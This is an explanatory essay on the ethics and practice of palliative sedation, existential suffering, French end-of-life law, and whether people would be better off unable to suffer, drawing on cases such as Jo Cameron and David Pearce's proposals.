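Sedation is supposed to end suffering, but it leaves the patient unable to report it, so staff mostly judge comfort by watching. *Do palliative care patients and relatives think it would be acceptable*, a study of attitudes to brain monitoring, notes that nobody has fully validated the existing observation scales for palliative care, and that unresponsive patients may still be aware. Six, Laureys and colleagues (2018), in *Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)*, planned to compare caregivers' observations with objective measurements for these reasons.

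The bispectral index is a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrical activity in the brain. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Takla and colleagues cite a preliminary study of sedated cancer patients in which scores could stay above 60 in people who appeared unconscious. They also cite research on patients in a vegetative state, some of whom showed the expected brain response to spoken commands and answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner.

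These findings show that a motionless person may be aware, but not that sedated patients often suffer. The vegetative patients had brain injuries and were not on sedatives. A score above 60 means that a brain is more active than is normal during surgery, which might reflect distress, a dream or light sleep. For *An easier way to die?* (2025), Bazata, Meesters and colleagues interviewed 59 German palliative care workers, many of whom thought that sedated patients died more peacefully. But one physiotherapist had heard patients say after waking that they had been in hell. This account is second-hand and comes from one person, but patients sedated until death cannot report what they experienced.

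If a patient was screaming before sedation and is now still, she is probably more comfortable. But in the worst case, sedation could stop her from showing pain without reducing it, as a paralysing drug does. This is a good reason to continue painkillers during sedation, and to test whether brain monitoring would detect distress that staff miss.

### One patient, three treatments

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is a test for acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Takla, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *A conscious choice*, give four conditions for such an act to be permissible:

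- The act itself is good or morally neutral.
- The person acting intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect outweighs the bad one.

Doctors have mostly used the doctrine of double effect to defend giving painkillers that might hasten death, and British and American courts have acquitted doctors on this basis. But if careful sedation rarely shortens life, the harder question is whether unconsciousness is itself a bad effect.

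Takla and colleagues apply the doctrine to an imaginary patient, Mr Holmes. He is 75, has bowel cancer that has spread to his lungs and liver, and probably has a week or two to live. He is afraid of pain and asks his doctor to keep him comfortable, even if that means losing consciousness.

The doctor starts with morphine. It may make the patient drowsy, as opioids do to about a quarter of the patients who take them near the end of life. The drowsiness is a side effect, not the source of the pain relief. The relief outweighs it, and almost nobody objects to this treatment.

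After three days the morphine is not enough, so the doctor adds midazolam and increases the dose until the patient looks comfortable. She is now relieving his suffering by reducing his consciousness. She could say that she intends only to sedate him and that complete unconsciousness, if it occurs, is a side effect. But she intends some loss of consciousness from the start, so someone who thinks any such loss is bad will still object.

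In another version of the story, Mr Holmes is anxious about pain and delirium in the coming days, has no close family or friends, and asks to be deeply asleep and never wake. The doctor gives him morphine and a low dose of propofol in order to make him unconscious. He quickly loses consciousness and dies five days later.

| | Morphine for pain | Midazolam, increased as needed | Propofol, straight to unconsciousness |
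|---|---|---|---|
| Is reduced consciousness intended? | No | Yes, as far as relief requires | Yes, completely |
| Permissible if reduced consciousness is always bad? | Yes | No | No |
| Permissible if it can be neutral or good for him? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the benefit to him outweighs any risk of an earlier death |

The choice of drug matters less than this suggests, because enough midazolam will make anyone unconscious. The more important difference is what the doctor does when Mr Holmes is comfortable but still awake. A doctor who is titrating (adjusting the dose to its effect) stops increasing the dose, whereas a doctor aiming at unconsciousness keeps increasing it. This partly answers the common criticism that nobody can be sure what a doctor intends, because what she does next is better evidence of her intention than what she says about it.

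Under the European framework, a doctor should not start with deep sedation for Mr Holmes. He fears suffering that may never become refractory, and by the framework's definition, deep sedation for moderate symptoms is not palliative sedation.

### Is it wrong to aim at unconsciousness?

The ethicist Daniel Sulmasy thinks it is almost always wrong for doctors to intentionally make a dying patient unconscious to relieve suffering. Lee (2026) sets out his argument in *The last low whispers revisited* before criticising it. Sulmasy regards consciousness as a basic human good because people need it for everything distinctively human. Dying patients can use it to settle questions about their lives, take part in decisions and teach the people around them. He accepts that doctors need not preserve consciousness in all circumstances, but he thinks losing it is always bad, so a doctor may not intend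 that loss as a way of relieving suffering. He considers sleep and surgical anaesthesia different because they restore a person's abilities later, which sedation until death does not.

Sulmasy does allow sedatives when the doctor's aim is to calm overexcited nerve cells, even if the patient will very probably lose consciousness as a side effect. He also makes an exception for patients whose symptoms have "colonized" their consciousness, leaving them no real chance of enjoying anything that consciousness makes possible.

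The palliative care physician Timothy Quill and his colleagues defend both titrated sedation and rapid sedation to unconsciousness. They accept that both risk hastening death, but argue that neither is euthanasia because the doctor does not intend to kill. This is a good reply to the charge of killing, but it does not address Sulmasy's objection, which would stand even if sedation never shortened anyone's life.

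Takla and colleagues address that objection by arguing that the value of consciousness depends on what it contains, and that near death the contents can be mostly bad. Between 59% and 88% of patients in palliative care units become delirious in their last hours to weeks, and someone who does not know where he is or who is holding his hand may get little from being awake. Even a clear-headed patient may reasonably not want any further experience. But Freud, dying of cancer, preferred pain to a clouded mind, and some religious patients believe that their suffering has a purpose. Takla and colleagues conclude that the decision should depend on the patient's values, because it is hard to see why doctors should impose the view that consciousness is always valuable on someone who does not share it.

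Sulmasy is right that patients can lose something by being sedated. One hospital chaplain told Bazata's team that sedation was a "premature parting", because patients who are awake near the end can say goodbye in a way that everyone understands. But Mr Holmes has nobody to say goodbye to, and it is up to him to decide how much the loss matters.

Lee argues that Sulmasy's position fails even if losing consciousness is a real harm. Amputation also harms a patient, but surgeons may intentionally remove an infected leg to save his life. Lee explains this with a "principle of overall benefit", under which a doctor may, other things being equal, intentionally take away a part or function of a patient if that is the least harmful way to benefit him overall. Lee applies the principle only where the patient or a surrogate has asked for the treatment. Sulmasy instead explains amputation as sacrificing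 a part to preserve the whole person or his higher functions. Sedation until death preserves neither, so it would be impermissible on Sulmasy's account, though permissible on Lee's.

Surgery gives some reason to prefer Lee's explanation. If a patient dies on the operating table, the anaesthetic has not restored any of his abilities, yet his family would be glad that he had it. It benefited him while he was unconscious by sparing him the pain of the operation. Sedation can benefit a dying patient in the same way.

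Lee also argues that Sulmasy's view undermines the case for the sedation he permits. Whatever a doctor intends, a treatment should do more good than harm. If unconsciousness until death were always worse than the suffering it relieved, a drug that was almost certain to cause it would usually be a bad choice. Sulmasy could reply that the drug might still calm the nerve cells while the patient stays awake. This reply works only if unconsciousness is bad enough to outweigh relief in every case, but not so bad that doctors shouldn't risk it for a small chance of keeping the patient awake. Lee finds this range suspiciously narrow, and it is hard to see an independent reason to think that the badness of unconsciousness falls within it.

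Lee's last argument concerns Mara, who is dying and already unconscious. Her doctors could wake her. She would then suffer unbearably until she died, but she could still do something valuable, such as face her suffering bravely. If unconsciousness were harming her overall, her doctors ought to wake her, and it seems clear that they ought not to. Sulmasy might answer that Mara's consciousness would be effectively colonised. But his exception would then cover many of the patients for whom doctors consider deep sedation, and he and Lee would have little left to disagree about.

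Sulmasy's argument depends mainly on two premises: that losing consciousness is bad for a patient even when he would experience little except suffering, and that a doctor may not intend something bad for a patient even when the patient benefits overall and agrees to it. Sulmasy nearly gives up the first premise by making an exception for colonised consciousness. Amputation is a counterexample to the second, unless medicine may benefit people only by preserving their lives or abilities. But relieving pain in the last week of life is a benefit even if it does neither. Doctors may therefore sometimes aim to make a patient unconscious.

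That does not mean doctors should start with deep sedation. Lee's principle requires the least harmful means, and a patient who has lighter sedation first may find it enough and be glad of the extra days. But Takla and colleagues point out that a doctor who raises the dose gradually has to wait for signs of distress before each increase, so the patient may suffer in the meantime. Waiting a few hours seems acceptable for most people, but less so for someone whose breathing is failing.

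### Anaesthesia for the dying

Some patients want more certainty of being unconscious than sedation offers. Takla and colleagues propose that doctors should be able to offer them general anaesthesia until death. In 1995 the anaesthetist and palliative care physician John Moyle described two patients who died peacefully after four and nine days on the anaesthetic propofol. He infused the drug very slowly, at doses such as 5 mg an hour, because the usual fast injection can stop a patient's breathing. A Swedish unit later treated 22 patients with propofol infusions for one to 14 days.

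Under the proposal, doctors would offer anaesthesia only to patients likely to die within two weeks, so that lack of food would not become a separate cause of death. If a patient lived longer, doctors could wake him and ask what he wanted. Patients would have to understand beforehand that they would probably have no chance to change their minds and might wake unexpectedly. Hospitals would also have to find anaesthetists who could be spared from surgery.

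Takla and colleagues stress that anaesthetising a dying patient is not euthanasia. Doctors can stop an anaesthetic if they turn out to be wrong about how long the patient has to live. Anaesthesia also achieves its aim once the patient is unconscious, whereas euthanasia succeeds only when the patient is dead.

Another objection is that if patients may decide for themselves what consciousness is worth, people who are not dying could ask for the same treatment. Takla and colleagues reply in *A conscious choice* that doctors still weigh risks against benefits, and do not give morphine for a stubbed toe just because the patient thinks the risk is worthwhile. Long-term anaesthesia exposes someone who is not dying to a risk of death that they would not otherwise face. That risk justifies refusing most such requests, but it would no longer be a reason to refuse if someone invented a safe way to stay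 unconscious for years.

The case for anaesthesia also depends on whether it makes patients less aware than sedation does. In a British online survey, 88% of people wanted the option of being unconscious at the end of life, and Takla and colleagues argue that propofol is the most reliable way to provide it. They cite a rate of accidental awareness under general anaesthesia of about one in 136,000 when doctors do not also use paralysing drugs, but that figure comes from surgery. Moyle's patients were not anaesthetised deeply enough for an operation, and 5 mg an hour is far below the European framework's starting dose of propofol, which is 70 mg an hour for a 70 kg patient. A dying patient on a very slow infusion could be more aware than the surgical figure suggests. Doctors could find out by comparing brain activity in patients on propofol and on midazolam, and they should do so before promising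 patients that they will feel nothing.

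## Is existential suffering a reason to sedate?

Suppose Ruth is dying of ovarian cancer. Drugs control her pain and nausea, and she can breathe easily. But she needs help to wash and to turn over in bed, she can't concentrate on a book, and she sees no point in the time she has left. She tells her doctor that being awake has become unbearable and asks to sleep until she dies.

Existential suffering like Ruth's concerns meaning, dignity, dependence or death rather than a bodily symptom. Her reasons are typical. Garcia (2025), in *“Suffering is only intolerable when nobody cares”… is it?*, cites a study in which dependence, loss of autonomy and hopelessness were common reasons for continuous deep sedation for existential suffering.

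### Why doctors disagree

Some doctors think Ruth's distress is not a medical problem. Gabl, Feichtner and Weixler (2024), in *Sedation indicated?*, argue that existential suffering is not an illness and may be an appropriate response to what has happened to the patient. They would first check whether she is depressed, because depression needs treatment. If she is not, they think that drugs mostly fail and that only she can ease her suffering, by finding something that still matters to her, though staff can help by listening. They quote Cicely Saunders, who founded the modern hospice movement and wrote that staff who can do nothing "will still have to be prepared to stay".

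Many doctors would nevertheless sedate her, especially if she had only days to live. In the surveys that Gabl and colleagues review, between 45% and 88% of physicians accepted continuous sedation for existential suffering in the last days of life. Only 5% to 42% accepted it for a patient with at least several weeks left.

In Austrian palliative care units, existential distress was an indication for 32% of sedations in the last two weeks of life. A patient can have several indications at once, so this doesn't mean that a third of sedated patients were otherwise comfortable, as Ruth was.

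### What the European framework adds for existential suffering

The European framework accepts refractory existential suffering as a reason for palliative sedation. Statement 6 gives three reasons for extra caution:

- The distress can change a great deal over time, and people may adapt to it, so it is much harder to establish that it is refractory. Ruth might feel differently after a visit from her brother.
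- The other treatments, with or without drugs, do little harm. Doctors therefore lose little by trying them first.
- The patient may not be close to death. Someone can find life pointless with months to live, and deep sedation without fluids would then kill her.

Under Statement 14, experts in palliative care must assess the psychological, social and spiritual sides of such distress, and consult other professionals if necessary, before anyone calls it refractory. In the final round of voting, 95% of the panel agreed with the statement.

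The 2009 text required repeated assessment by clinicians who were skilled in psychological care and had a relationship with the patient. It also required them to try standard treatments for anxiety, depression and existential distress. The final statement that Surges and colleagues published drops all of these requirements. A patient who reaches a hospice with a week to live may have no time to build a relationship with a clinician, which is a good reason to relax that requirement. But dropping "repeated" seems a mistake, because if Ruth's distress fluctuates, a single assessment could fall on her worst day.

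### The American position

The American Medical Association's *Sedation to Unconsciousness in End-of-Life Care* (2022) rules out what Ruth is asking for. It allows doctors to offer such sedation for refractory clinical symptoms but "not to respond to existential suffering" that arises from death anxiety, isolation or loss of control. It recommends social, psychological or spiritual support instead. The opinion covers only sedation to unconsciousness, so it leaves open whether a doctor could make her drowsy.

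A resolution proposed at the AMA in 2019 called for a review of this passage, partly because other treatments can help with existential suffering, but the passage is still in the AMA's code. The US National Hospice and Palliative Care Organization has been less definite. It was "unable to reach consensus" on sedation for mainly nonphysical suffering, according to *Palliative Sedation for Existential Suffering*, an article from CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre.

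The AMA's examples of existential suffering differ in how much other people can relieve them. If Ruth is isolated, people can visit her, and sedating her because nobody had visited would be wrong. Therapy may ease her fear of death. But in her last week nobody can give her back control of her body, and the opinion has no further recommendation for her if support has failed.

### Do doctors give up too early?

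Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras (2026), in *Reframing sedation for existential suffering*, argue that doctors often call existential suffering refractory before they can know whether it is. They imagine a doctor who gives gabapentin, a slow-acting drug, to a patient in acute pain. When she is still in pain the next day, he declares the pain refractory and sedates her. Most clinicians would find this unacceptable, yet doctors do something similar when they sedate a despairing patient before psychotherapy has had time to work.

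Correa-Morales and colleagues also complain that doctors sedate patients without trying treatments that might work quickly. They suggest psilocybin (the active ingredient in magic mushrooms), the anaesthetic ketamine, the sedative dexmedetomidine and magnetic stimulation of the brain. Randomised trials support all four, but they acknowledge that evidence from palliative care is limited. They cite a report on one patient with advanced cancer for ketamine, and a report on two patients and an early feasibility trial for magnetic stimulation. There is more evidence for psilocybin, including a randomised trial in which depression and anxiety fell substantially in people with life-threatening cancer.

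They reply that long sedation for existential suffering has even less evidence supporting it. This is a fair point about benefit but less persuasive about reliability, because enough midazolam will certainly make Ruth unconscious, whereas psilocybin may do nothing for her.

Teresa Moura, a nurse in an acute palliative care unit, agrees with both complaints in *Bridging theory-practice gaps in sedation for existential suffering* (2026), but points out that patients with days or weeks to live may die before psilocybin or ketamine helps them. This objection is stronger for psilocybin, which usually involves preparation and follow-up sessions, than for ketamine, which can lift depression within hours.

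How many treatments doctors should try therefore depends on how long the patient has to live. If Ruth has three months, her doctors should try several before they call her suffering refractory. If she has four days, one quick attempt may be all that is reasonable. Deep sedation is also most dangerous for patients with months to live, so the need to try other treatments first is strongest for the patients whom a mistake would harm most.

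### Sedation with a planned awakening

The European framework recognises sedation as a bridge to slower treatments, although Correa-Morales and colleagues say that no guideline does, and Moura repeats this claim. Surges and colleagues describe transient sedation, which gives a patient temporary relief while another treatment takes effect, and respite sedation, which gives her a break from a situation that has become too much for her. She regains consciousness after both. Under the 2009 framework, this kind of sedation lasted 6 to 24 hours.

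Ruth's doctors could let her sleep from one evening until the following afternoon and then ask how she feels. If she is rested and wants to see her brother, her distress was not refractory. If she wakes to the same despair after several rounds of sedation, they have much better reason to think it is refractory. Respite sedation also suits a patient whose distress comes and goes, because she can sleep through the worst periods and be awake for the rest. Even Gabl and colleagues, who think drugs are the wrong response to existential suffering, accept respite sedation as a way for patients to recover their emotional strength.

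The test has drawbacks. Ruth may dread waking up, so her doctors should explain beforehand that they will wake her and why. The test would also take up a good part of the time left to someone with three days to live.

### France's right to sedation

French law comes closer than most to giving Ruth what she wants. Since 2016, the Claeys-Leonetti law has given patients a right to continuous deep sedation until death. According to Parlons fin de vie (2026), an information site, the sedation relieves refractory suffering in the terminal phase of a serious and incurable illness, or prevents such suffering when life-sustaining treatment stops. Doctors give painkillers alongside the sedatives and withdraw life-sustaining treatment only once the patient is calm. The illness must also threaten the patient's life in the short term, according to La Grande Conversation (2026).

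This description does not limit the right to sedation to cases of bodily suffering. Ruth might therefore qualify in her last days if her doctors agree that her distress is refractory.

Few patients seem to use the right. A 2023 evaluation by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that doctors rarely used this sedation. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports an estimated prevalence of 0.9%, with more use in specialist palliative care units than in palliative beds on other wards. The figure from France's overseas departments is much higher, possibly because doctors there counted sedations that did not follow the 2016 procedure. Neither figure is reliable because, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the evaluators found no consolidated data. Hospitals have had to record these sedations only since January 2025.

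### What the 2026 law adds

In *L'aide à mourir au miroir des limites du droit existant*, Mesnage (2025) writes that opponents of assisted dying called the existing French law a "national treasure" that could deal with any unrelievable suffering at the end of life. Supporters of reform thought it insufficient even for people close to death. Parliament passed the law on aid in dying on 15 July 2026, and President Macron promulgated it in August.

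| | Deep sedation until death | Aid in dying |
|---|---|---|
| How close to death? | Life at risk in the short term | Terminal phase, or an advanced phase of irreversible decline |
| What suffering? | Refractory, or expected when life-sustaining treatment stops | Linked to the illness, and either refractory or, if the patient has refused or stopped a treatment, unbearable in her own view |
| What happens? | Doctors keep the patient unconscious until she dies | The patient takes a lethal drug; a doctor or nurse gives it only if she physically cannot |
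| When? | Since 2016 | Expected from January 2027 |

The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026), also requires the patient to be an adult, a French citizen or settled resident, and able to make a free and informed decision. The doctor must consult colleagues and give a decision within 15 days. The patient must then wait at least two days before confirming her request.

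The law formally came into force on 20 August, but AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can use it until the government issues decrees. Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier 2027* (2026) reports that the health minister promised these for January 2027, with the law applying from that month. The main decree was still a draft on 2 December, according to Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026).

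The new law may not help Ruth, because psychological suffering alone can never qualify a patient for aid in dying. *Amendement n° 2* (Peu and Bourouaha, 2026) proposed this exclusion in response to concerns from the national medical council. The law does not mention existential suffering, but if that counts as psychological, Ruth cannot have aid in dying while drugs control her symptoms, although she might still get deep sedation near the end. She could arguably qualify if she stopped her painkillers and found the pain unbearable, but it would be strange to require that of her.

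### Should bodily and existential suffering count equally?

Suppose the man in the next bed is as close to death as Ruth and can't get his breath. Both say that being awake is unbearable, and their doctors have nothing left that is likely to help. Since both are suffering and want it to stop, it is hard to see why he should get deep sedation and she should not.

Gabl and colleagues would answer that his breathlessness is a symptom of disease and Ruth's despair is not. But labour pain isn't a symptom of disease either, and doctors relieve it. They might add that despair can be a fitting response to dying, but as Kahane said of grief, a fitting feeling may still be bad enough to justify relief. Ruth also has no future decisions that her despair could usefully inform.

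The cautions in statement 6 are better reasons for treating the two patients differently. But they concern how doctors can know that suffering is refractory and how close the patient is to death, so they justify stricter checks for Ruth but not refusing her sedation once she has passed them.

A more serious worry is that sedation will replace company and care. Gabl and colleagues argue that existentially suffering patients benefit only from other people's support, which staff can no longer give once a patient is unconscious. They also suspect that sedation sometimes relieves the staff. In an Austrian survey, the strain of caring for despairing patients showed in more requests for sedation or psychotropic drugs and less contact with patients. Other researchers found that doctors with more burnout were more likely to choose continuous deep sedation. Exhausted doctors may have sicker patients,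 but we would also expect this pattern if some doctors were sedating people they could no longer bear to sit with.

Saunders thought suffering is intolerable only when nobody cares. Garcia doubts this, because people still ask for euthanasia in countries with some of the best end-of-life care. Those requests are weak evidence against Saunders, because a country can have good care on average while a particular patient has nobody to talk to. Still, good company probably doesn't make every dying person's despair bearable.

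If company helps Ruth, her suffering is not refractory and her doctors should not sedate her. If they have seriously tried company and it has not helped, keeping her awake to keep trying gives her nothing she wants. The worry about company is therefore a reason to offer it first and to keep visiting during any respite sedation, but not to refuse deep sedation in her last days.

That assumes somebody has offered her proper care. Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, cites French auditors' calculation that giving every general practitioner continuing training in palliative care would take more than a century at the current pace. Under the draft decree on aid in dying, the procedure ends if a patient wants palliative care and cannot get it. The same rule for sedation would leave Ruth with neither care nor relief. Her doctor would do better to offer respite sedation while looking for a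 palliative care team, and to ask someone who is not worn out from looking after her to judge whether her suffering is refractory.

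## Would people be better off unable to suffer?

Deep sedation stops a patient's suffering by stopping nearly all her experience. A more ambitious treatment would leave people awake and active but unable to suffer. None exists yet, but some people are born unable to feel pain, and at least one of them also feels very little anxiety. Their lives give some idea of what everyone else might gain or lose.

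### Born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain. The condition is rare, and a child usually has it only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the same gene. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the genes that can cause it.

| Gene | What goes wrong | Other effects |
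|---|---|---|
| NTRK1 | Nerve cells that sense pain do not survive development | Inability to sweat, unstable heart rate and temperature |
| SCN9A | The nerve cells exist but cannot signal properly | Often no sense of smell |
| PRDM12 | The nerve cells never form | Fewer tears, occasionally an inability to sweat |

Children with congenital insensitivity to pain bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a series of 35 patients with the NTRK1 form who had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, or about ten each. Some people with the condition die because nobody detects an injury or illness, according to *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain*. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024) write in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* that careful medical attention can lengthen patients'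 lives.

The lack of pain does not explain all of this harm. Children with the NTRK1 form overheat because they cannot sweat, and some have intellectual disabilities that make it harder to learn what to avoid. The SCN9A form is a fairer test of what the lack of pain does. Another paper titled *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with this form who bit her fingers while teething without showing distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she did not seem to be in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks. By five she had learned not to bite her fingers, and she got upset when she saw blood.

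People with congenital insensitivity to pain can still suffer from fear, grief and loneliness. Their injuries show that living without pain is dangerous, but they don't show what would happen to someone who could not suffer at all.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, comes closer to being unable to suffer. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that after a hand operation at 66 that normally leaves patients in considerable pain, she rated her pain at zero and took only paracetamol. She often noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled the burn. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had not panicked even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words in mid-sentence.

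Cameron's genes affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a cannabis-like substance made by the body that influences pain, fear and mood. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, in a stretch that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut the same stretch out of human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half.

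*Profile*, a 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Cameron as having a full life. She taught children with special needs, married twice, gets on well with her two children, and cries at sad films. The post goes too far in calling her apparently incapable of any form of suffering. In *A world without pain*, a discussion forum post, patience_limited quotes the journalist Ariel Levy, who wrote that Cameron has never felt extremes of dread or grief but does have "bearable suffering".

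Cameron is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could be kind or love a family without ever feeling anguish. But her case cannot show how people like her usually fare. Researchers heard about her because she had reached 66 in good health and her doctors were curious. They would never have heard about someone with the same genes who ignored appendicitis and died at 20.

It is also uncertain whether the two mutations made her the way she is. Her son inherited the deletion without the variant and feels somewhat less pain than most people, which is consistent with the mutations being the cause. The variant alone cannot explain much, because roughly 45% of people carry at least one copy, and *Functional Variation in the FAAH Gene Is Directly Associated with Subjective Well-Being* links it to lower well-being. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large database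 of genetic and health information, and found a few people with both mutations, none of whom had unusual resistance to pain.

The database could have missed people like Cameron, who did not realise she was different until she was 65. But striking genetic claims often fail when checked against such a database. Newton, Charman and colleagues (2026) found in *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* that mutations linked to painful disorders had no such effect among people in the same database.

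### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants everyone to live without suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so.

Pearce observes that people spend much of their lives trying to be happy and mostly fail, and he thinks the reason is biological. Feedback mechanisms in the brain pull mood back towards a set level, so even lottery winners and newlyweds soon feel much as they did before. Evolution favoured these mechanisms because discontented animals left more offspring, not because discontent was good for the animals. Political and economic reforms cannot change these mechanisms, so Pearce would change them directly, using drugs at first and genetic engineering later. He defends the project by appealing to negative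 utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, but thinks people with many other moral views could support it.

Pearce wants people to have "gradients" of well-being, so that bad events still feel worse than good ones, rather than the same bliss all the time. A rat that can stimulate its own reward system will do so for days and neglect its food, much as Portenoy's patient neglected her family.

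Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with numbers. Suppose feelings now range from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy). Pearce would shift the range to run from +50 to +150. A burn that used to feel like −40 would then feel like +60, and a pleasant walk that used to feel like +10 would feel like +110. The two experiences would still be 50 points apart. Someone who always picks the option that feels best would make the same choices as before, because adding 100 to every option does not change which is best.

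Nobody knows whether a brain could work this way. Existing drugs may compress the range of feeling instead of shifting it, as escitalopram seemed to do when it made volunteers less responsive to wins and losses. If the range shrank to a fifth of its size, the burn and the walk would be only 10 points apart, and a person might be slow to take her hand off the stove.

### Can anyone copy Cameron's biology?

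Attempts to turn Cameron's case into a treatment have gone badly. Several drug companies had already developed drugs that block FAAH, but by 2023 none were in clinical use, according to Mikaeili and colleagues. In a 2016 trial, one such drug killed a volunteer and put five others in hospital, apparently because it also acted on other targets. A review described in NeuRA's *New psychiatric treatments to boost brain ‘bliss molecule’ not yet delivering* found little evidence that these drugs help in psychiatry either.

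Pfizer's drug raised anandamide about tenfold but did not usefully relieve arthritis pain. Anandamide in Cameron's blood was raised by only 70%, so unless levels in her brain are far higher, anandamide alone probably does not explain why she feels so little pain.

The Far Out Initiative, a small company founded in 2023 to pursue Pearce's aims, has given up trying to reproduce Cameron's condition. It had planned to offer people a temporary gene therapy at a Caribbean clinic and to breed farm animals with her mutations. In *An Update* (2026), the company drops both plans and accepts that the failed Pfizer trial undermined its theory, that it should have taken the UK Biobank carriers more seriously, and that its method could not deliver the genetic changes. It also argues that changing an adult's body chemistry could not reproduce Cameron's condition, because her genes shaped her brain from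 before birth.

A mouse experiment described by Mckenzie and colleagues supports that last point. Deleting the PRDM12 gene in embryos impaired the animals' sense of pain, but deleting it in mature nerve cells left most of their pain responses intact.

The Far Out Initiative now hopes to use focused ultrasound on four brain circuits that it associates with chronic distress, while preserving the response to real threats. In May 2026 the company was seeking $100,000 for about a year of preparatory work, including its founder's full-time leadership.

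### Does a warning have to hurt?

The injuries of children who feel no pain are the main evidence that suffering protects people. But the British girl's case shows that other signals can provide some of that protection, since she learned a rule about biting and got upset at blood. These signals come late, however. Blood appears after the cut, and Cameron smelled her burns after they had happened. Peter Attia's *What if you never felt pain or anxiety* points out that her hip was severely damaged by the time she noticed anything wrong.

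A faster signal might not be enough. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build one for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet, as he and Philip Yancey recount in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993). Sensors in gloves and socks set off a sound or light when the pressure became dangerous, but patients ignored it. His team then replaced the sound with an electric shock, but patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would have triggered it. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and out of the person's control. The indifference of patients with pain asymbolia also suggests that a warning has to be unpleasant to work.

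Pearce could reply that Brand added an alarm to an ordinary brain, in which a beep matters little. In the brain Pearce imagines, danger would cause a large drop in well-being, and people might respond to that as fast as they now respond to pain. This is possible, but removing pain would be reckless until somebody demonstrates it.

The argument that suffering is useful because it warns people of harm justifies much less suffering than people have. A burn needs to hurt long enough to make someone pull away and protect the wound. Nerve pain that continues for twenty years after an injury has healed does not warn of any danger, and neither does a panic attack in a supermarket.

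### Would people still mourn?

Cameron's first husband had bipolar disorder and died by suicide. She was back at work the day after the funeral. She told Levy that this sounds cold but she isn't, and that when you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else.

Many people would find this disturbing, because they think grief is part of love. Some of what grief does could continue without suffering. A widow could think about her husband every day, keep his letters and look after his mother. In Pearce's range, she might fall from +120 to +55 when he died and take years to recover, so his death would still affect her more than anything else in her life.

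The objection is harder to answer if grief matters because it is a fitting response to loss, rather than because of what it leads people to do. A signal that produced all the same behaviour would then leave something out, though that may not be suffering. A dying man may hope that his wife will miss him badly but not be in agony. If the fall to +55 counts as missing him, he could get both wishes. If it doesn't, because she would still feel better than most people do on their wedding day, love does require her to be able to suffer. People's intuitions differ here, and Cameron's case cannot settle the question, because her return to work doesn't show how much she loved the man she lost.

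### Would anyone protest?

In *Medical Nemesis*, the social critic Ivan Illich argued that modern medicine turns pain into a demand for more drugs and hospital care, and ultimately for unconsciousness. On this view, people seek anaesthesia when they might otherwise have asked what was wrong with their society.

Cameron has strong political opinions and goes to protests, so a person does not need to suffer much to object to how things are. However, she may be objecting on behalf of people who do suffer. The concern that people would tolerate bad conditions is more serious for a society in which nobody suffers. Workers whose factory is slowly poisoning them might know this and prefer clean air, and that preference would be some signal that conditions should change. But if they felt wonderful anyway, they might not bother to strike.

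Their employer would also have less reason to change anything. For example, supporters of the Far Out Initiative's abandoned plan for farm animals expected farms to welcome animals that did not suffer, and Astral Codex Ten suggested that campaigners could keep fighting factory farming, only less desperately. But if the animals did not suffer, campaigners would lose one of their main reasons to campaign. A worker with damaged lungs, however, has a complaint even if he is cheerful. Protest therefore seems to require that people can recognise an injustice and care enough to act, which need not involve suffering. The greater danger is that whoever controls the technology will alter the workers because that is cheaper than improving the factory.

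### Can people value what they would not suffer to lose?

There is little support for the version of this objection that says people enjoy good things only by contrast with bad ones. Cameron's life has had few emotional lows, and she seems to enjoy it a great deal.

A better version of the argument is that part of valuing something seems to be minding when it is in danger. If a man says he values his daughter's safety but would feel nothing if she were in danger, it is natural to doubt him. Klein makes a similar link between minding pain and caring about one's body.

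But people can mind things in different ways. Levy, quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, says that when something bad happens, Cameron immediately looks for a way to improve the situation and does not dwell on it. The father could likewise focus fully on his daughter's danger and do anything to get her out of it, without feeling dread. He would need to see her injury as much worse than her safety and be strongly moved by the difference. Valuing her does not obviously require more than that, though a treatment that made him indifferent would certainly stop him from valuing her.

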